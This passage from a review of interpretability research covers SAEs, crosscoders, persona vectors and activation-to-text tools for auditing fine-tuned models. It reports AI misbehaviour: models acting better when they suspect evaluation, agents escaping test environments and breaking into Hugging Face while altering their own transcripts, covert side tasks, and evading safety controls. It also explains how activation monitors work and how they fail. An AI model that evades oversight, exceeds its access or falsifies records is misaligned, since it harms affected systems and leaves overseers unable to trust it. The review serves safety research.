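*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a stricter test of labels. A judge model is given ten texts that strongly activate a latent, without being told which SAE the latent comes from. The latent passes only if one concept explains at least six of the texts and no rule about exact words, names or formatting could explain them. A "villain" latent that responds only to the word "evil" would fail. The test still covers only the encoder, so a researcher would also need to describe the steered answers without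 seeing the label, then compare that description with the label.

### Dictionaries for a changed model

The SAEs in the GPT-4o study and its open-weight replications have no latent for anything that fine-tuning created. If fine-tuning creates the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE will show two old latents rising by 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction is perfect, so nothing indicates that the direction is new. A new direction that the dictionary can't express at all appears only as a larger reconstruction error, which is worth checking but doesn't identify what has changed.

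A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and rebuilds both from a single list of active latents. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, sort latents by the share of their decoder length that belongs to the trained model:

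ρ = ‖d_after‖ / (‖d_before‖ + ‖d_after‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, and a value near 1 suggests that training created it. For shared latents, the angle between the two models' directions shows whether training rotated them. Sinha and colleagues compared six methods of preference training in three small models and found that the same method could have different effects in different models. In Llama and Qwen, the common method DPO rotated shared features and made preferences harder to read with a linear probe. An SAE trained on the model before DPO would misread the rotated features. Sinha and colleagues' own SAEs are a weak check on this because they were trained on only 200,000 tokens, compared with 266 million for Der and colleagues' SAE.

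Crosscoders can report new features that are not new. The original design penalises the total length of a latent's two directions in order to keep the dictionary sparse. Suppose that a concept has strength 0.3 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. For a latent with activation 1, training chooses a length r in each model to minimise

(strength − r)² + λr

which gives r = strength − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the fine-tuned model's direction gets a length of 1.5 and the original's gets zero. ρ is then exactly 1, so the crosscoder presents a concept that fine-tuning strengthened as one that it created. A crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model, and both will look exclusive.

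Minder and colleagues identified these two faults in 2025. To detect them, they measured how much of each supposedly exclusive latent was present in the other model's activations, which in the example would recover the missing 0.3. To fix the faults, they replaced the length penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of tokens. This greatly reduced false discoveries in a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, and the latents that remained specific to the chat model were easier to interpret. The fix matters for personas because a misaligned persona with a false ρ of 1 would appear to have been created by fine-tuning when it was already in the original model.

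In a second 2025 study, Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces. They compared activations from the models before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of text unrelated to the training data. The average difference was enough to identify the subject of the training, and steering with it produced text that resembled the training data. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning set, the traces largely disappeared.

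Most models in studies of emergent misalignment come from this kind of narrow fine-tuning. Some of the change researchers find in them could be a constant signal of the training subject, such as "medical advice" or "code", and a method that finds a persona in these models may fail on a model whose training mixed many subjects. The harmless controls in the replication on Llama, Qwen and Gemma remove much of this subject signal.

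### Describing a whole turn

Ordinary SAEs also process one token at a time, whereas a persona is expressed over a whole answer. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. Averaging removes most of what varies from token to token, such as the current word and its grammar, and keeps what persists, such as the subject, the tone and perhaps the character. It also leaves fewer activations to interpret. A 500-token answer with 128 active latents per token has 64,000, while the turn-averaged SAE has 128 for the whole answer.

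In one example, an assistant wrongly stated that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what an auditor would want to know. Der and colleagues picked this example because the contrast was clear, so the overall scores are a better guide. Their summary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports two tests judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge preferred the turn-averaged list of latents 77% of the time when asked which list described a turn more completely. When asked to use a list to identify the matching turn among ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged list and 95% with the ordinary one.

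The ordinary latents do better at identification because they often correspond to particular words and phrases in the turn, which are little help in recognising a persona. But at 74% accuracy, the turn-averaged description lost enough detail for one turn to be mistaken for another about a quarter of the time, so it suits a first pass over many conversations better than a close reading of one.

In the same experiments, Der and colleagues put averaged activations through the ordinary SAE, and its reconstruction error rose from 16% to 36% of the activations' squared length. An average over many tokens is unlike any single token the SAE was trained on. Persona vectors are also built from averages, so researchers who use an ordinary SAE to break one into named latents should check this error before they trust the names.

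### Judges, cut-offs and steering strength

Nearly all of these scores depend on judge models. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly matched the intended topic but received a concept rating of 0 on AxBench, which makes the overall score 0. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates tended to score answers higher than the judge did on some of the ratings. The trial did not show that the judge favoured any one steering method, but it was too small to rule this out. In the test of turn-averaged SAEs, one Claude model wrote the labels and another judged which labels were more complete, so the result may partly reflect a tendency of both models to favour the same kinds of description.

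Coherence cut-offs create a different problem, because they determine which answers count. Suppose strong steering produces 100 answers, of which 60 are garbled and 20 are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 20% of all answers but 50% of the coherent ones. The GPT-4o study allows at most 10% incoherent answers, which keeps this distortion small, since 20 misaligned answers would then be at most 22% of the coherent ones. A fixed limit can still change the ranking of latents. For example, it would exclude a latent that causes 60% misalignment with 11% incoherence but keep one that causes 30% with 9%. Wu and colleagues avoid relying on a single limit by showing how the ratings change over the whole range of steering strengths.

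Choosing the best strength after seeing the results inflates the score. Suppose that a latent's true misalignment rate is 5% at each of ten strengths, and a researcher samples 40 answers at each. The chance of at least 4 misaligned answers, or 10%, is about 14% at any one strength. The chance that it happens at one or more of the ten is

1 − 0.862¹⁰ ≈ 77%

A researcher who reports the highest rate will therefore usually report at least double the true one. Searching over hundreds of latents makes the overestimate larger. AxBench avoids this problem by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and scoring on the other half. The open-weight replication instead compares against random latents that are also tested at their best strength.

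Finally, a successful steering test doesn't identify the direction the model itself uses. Suppose the later layers produce cruel answers in proportion to the sum of an activation's first two numbers. Adding (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) will have the same effect, though the two directions are at right angles and the model may normally use only one of them. Partly random dictionaries probably do well at editing for a similar reason. The second set of latents in the BLOCK-EM experiments is another example of different directions with the same effect. It is therefore much safer to conclude that a latent causes misalignment than that it is the misaligned persona.

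### Checks for a persona claim

A study that claims to have found a persona changed by fine-tuning should be able to show most of the following:

1. A difference of means and an ordinary probe, built from the same examples, give a similar answer. If they work better than the SAE latent, the study should use them for measurement and keep the latent as a clue.
2. The latent, or one very close to it, turns up again in a dictionary trained with a different random seed and a different L0.
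3. Someone who hasn't seen the label describes the steered answers in similar terms. The latent also responds to the same character in another language, another format and a polite tone.
4. The shift is larger than in a model fine-tuned on harmless data about the same subject, and the SAE copies the fine-tuned model's activations about as well as the original's. If the study says that the feature is new, a repaired crosscoder or a direct measurement in the original model agrees.
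5. The steering strength comes from one set of questions and the reported rate from another. Random latents get the same number of attempts, as do equally sinister latents that did not rise during fine-tuning.
6. The paper gives the rate of incoherent answers beside the rate of misaligned ones, and people have graded a sample of both.
7. Steering repairs the fine-tuned model, and blocking the direction during training prevents the broad misbehaviour but not the narrow skill.
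8. The result survives when the harmful examples make up a small part of a varied training set.

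## Use in audits of released models

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers know what is wrong with the model because they caused it, and they can compare it with a copy trained on harmless data. A developer about to release a new model has neither advantage. Post-training has changed many things at once, and if it introduced a bad trait, the developer doesn't know which one. Even the early warning from the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o depended on already knowing which latent to watch.

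Auditors therefore need another source of candidates. Anthropic has mostly started from odd behaviour in transcripts, and academic researchers have worked through lists of traits. Some newer tools are meant to describe the content of an activation in words.

### Latents in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. Anthropic's cards are probably the most complete public record of a company examining its own models' activations before release.

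In Anthropic's misalignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the model's September 2025 system card, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. This complicates any judgement of a model's character, because a model that treats a conversation as a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE latents that had become more active on these tests during post-training, and found some that responded to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often. Nanda lists this study among the cases that most influenced how the Google DeepMind team now chooses its work.

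Anthropic repeated the exercise on its next generation of models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might help with misuse somewhat more often in real use than in its evaluations. Alternatively, noticing that a request looks staged may be part of noticing that it looks suspicious. Suppressing one would then weaken the other, making the steered model more gullible than the model people use.

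The same card describes SAE latents, attribution graphs (maps of how latents influence one another and the output) and activation oracles as tools for investigating particular behaviours. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the model welfare section, Anthropic also examined emotion-related latents during "answer thrashing", when the model works out one answer but keeps writing another. These readings concern a temporary state, so a distress latent that is active during a hard problem is not evidence of an anxious persona.

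Anthropic's researchers usually find a worrying transcript first and then look for the latents that matter in it, a process Der and colleagues describe as unwieldy. For Opus 4.6, the researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents, but the process was still difficult, which is why turn-averaged SAEs were tried.

Anthropic selected latents more systematically for Claude Mythos Preview, whose card it published in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, the researchers used gradients to estimate which latents had the most causal influence, much as in OpenAI's latent attribution. They trained the SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot from post-training. An SAE trained this way can include features that post-training had created by then, whereas OpenAI trained its SAE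 for GPT-4o on the base model alone.

The labels for latents in Mythos Preview include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels name acts and feelings, not character traits, and a model could use the same latents to recognise manipulation in a file it is reading. To show that the latents represent traits of the model, an auditor would have to show that they recur across unrelated tasks and that steering with them changes what the model does.

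By September 2026, these analyses were used for a different purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, places them in a section on how far the alignment assessment can be trusted. Character traits are covered in the automated behavioural audit, which works from transcripts. The overall finding was that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5. The executive summary cites the behavioural audit, monitoring of internal use and an incident in outside testing as support for its alignment findings, but does not mention latents or probes.

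Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An independent reading of the activations would be more useful if the written reasoning is less trustworthy.

These audits cover models that many people use, which is an advantage over experiments on 7-billion-parameter models. But they are hard to check, because Anthropic chooses which transcripts to investigate and which latents to describe, and outsiders have neither the weights nor the dictionaries needed to repeat the analysis. Negative results are especially hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether there was anything to find.

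### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to have published nothing comparable on persona features in their released models. OpenAI's work on persona latents mostly concerns copies of models that its researchers deliberately made misaligned. Google DeepMind has built linear probes for Gemini, but they are designed to detect misuse by users, not traits of the model.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates how little of this research had reached practice. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The words "activation",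 "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found none of them in OpenAI's 51-page account either.

The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete them, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR also could not query the main model involved. Reading the activations might have shown whether the agents were in some unusual persona or were single-mindedly pursuing the task as the ordinary assistant, two explanations that call for different remedies.

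This use is more hoped for than demonstrated. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting in complex environments over long chains of thought, and this case fits that description. OpenAI concluded that a monitor reading the chain of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that monitor was not running at the time.

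### An audit of 53 traits in two open models

Anyone can repeat an audit of a model with open weights. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits describe a clinician, eight describe a primary-school teacher, nine describe an agent carrying out a task, and 19 are general, such as being evil or sarcastic. They steered the models with persona vectors and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 100, as in their tests of paired traits.

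A trait counted as a default if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from the strongest steering. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. The rest were classed as resistant, either because they started low and steering barely raised their scores, or because the extraction gave no usable contrast.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: default / steerable / resistant | gpt-oss-20b: default / steerable / resistant |
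|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and "evil" |
| Teacher (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Both models showed all nine agent traits by default, including resourcefulness, goal orientation and collaboration. They also showed the same six of the 17 clinician traits by default, including empathy, epistemic humility and trustworthiness. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the clinician traits desirable: these six and an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

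Steering had the largest effect on exaggerated and unhelpful styles. In Qwen, it most increased hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and over-identification with the patient. The five largest effects in gpt-oss included hyperbole, excessive validation and sycophancy. The two models differed most on general traits. Steering could induce nearly any of them in Qwen, while in gpt-oss a trait was either already present or often hard to induce. Because only one model from each developer was tested, the difference could come from size, architecture or post-training.

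Zeng and colleagues interpret the pattern as showing which traits training has encouraged and which it has suppressed. Part of the pattern follows from the scoring scale, however, because a trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points and will always count as a default. Most of the labels can also be obtained without the vectors. A quick screen using only unsteered answers and whether the model refused to produce examples of the trait gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. The full procedure took almost ten GPU-hours per trait in Qwen, or about 500 for the list, so reading a model's answers identifies its default traits nearly as well with far less compute.

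The scoring also has weaknesses. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so one of the audited models graded itself. Its results were similar to GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on a third model, but that check covered only three traits.

Vectors are more useful for a trait that a model refuses to show. For example, the "evil" vector worked in gpt-oss although it came from a more compliant fine-tune. That fine-tune's average evil score was 55.6 under the evil prompts and 3.8 under the opposite ones. An auditor who recorded gpt-oss as resistant to "evil" would have missed that anyone with its weights and the more compliant fine-tune could induce the trait. Zeng and colleagues have withheld the vector for this reason.

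A list of 53 traits is long by the standards of the field, but an audit using it could not have found a trait that no one had thought to include, such as a model's habit of flattering its own earlier work.

### Translating activations into text

Tools that translate activations into text do not need a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation x and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation:

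x → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → x̂

Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The pair is structured like an SAE, but with a passage of text in place of the short list of active latents.

Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 2). If the verbalizer writes "a sarcastic adviser", the reconstructor might return (3, 0, 2), with a squared error of 1. If it writes "a sarcastic adviser discussing tax", the reconstructor might return (3, 1, 2), with an error of zero. Training therefore rewards words that carry information about the activation.

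A probe returns a score, an SAE returns a list of latents, and a translator returns sentences. Sentences can describe combinations that no SAE dictionary contains, such as a tutor pretending not to know the answer. A translator also takes more compute than a probe or an SAE, because a language model as large as the one under study has to write each description.

Because the sentences are easy to read, an auditor may trust them too much. Training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or true. The two networks could in principle develop a private code in which an ordinary word stands for some direction, and a fluent verbalizer can fill gaps with plausible guesses. An auditor can at least check an SAE label against the texts that activate the latent. Descriptions may also omit a subtle persona even when it affects what the model does. If resentment towards the user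 adds only 0.1 to one number of the activation, for example, leaving it out of the description adds only 0.01 to the squared error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models. Some descriptions included facts about the user, such as occupation, that could be inferred from the conversation. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the tool indicated cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers corroborated their case studies with independent methods.

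In an auditing benchmark with a known right answer, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translator did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This is the best evidence that such tools can uncover a fault that nobody has specified in advance. But a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary post-training, since narrow fine-tuning is known to leave unusually readable traces.

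### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of explaining neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

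Lindsey's reasons come largely from recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these cases want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context led to the decision. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which is the part of the programme closest to research on personas and fine-tuning.

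The team's current projects include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so such a monitor has to meet a very high standard. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the true rate were 0.01%, a million completions would include 100 real cases. A monitor that caught 90% of them and raised a false alarm on 1% of the other completions would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Such a monitor could still help choose which transcripts to examine more closely, provided that something else checks its alarms and looks for the cases it misses.
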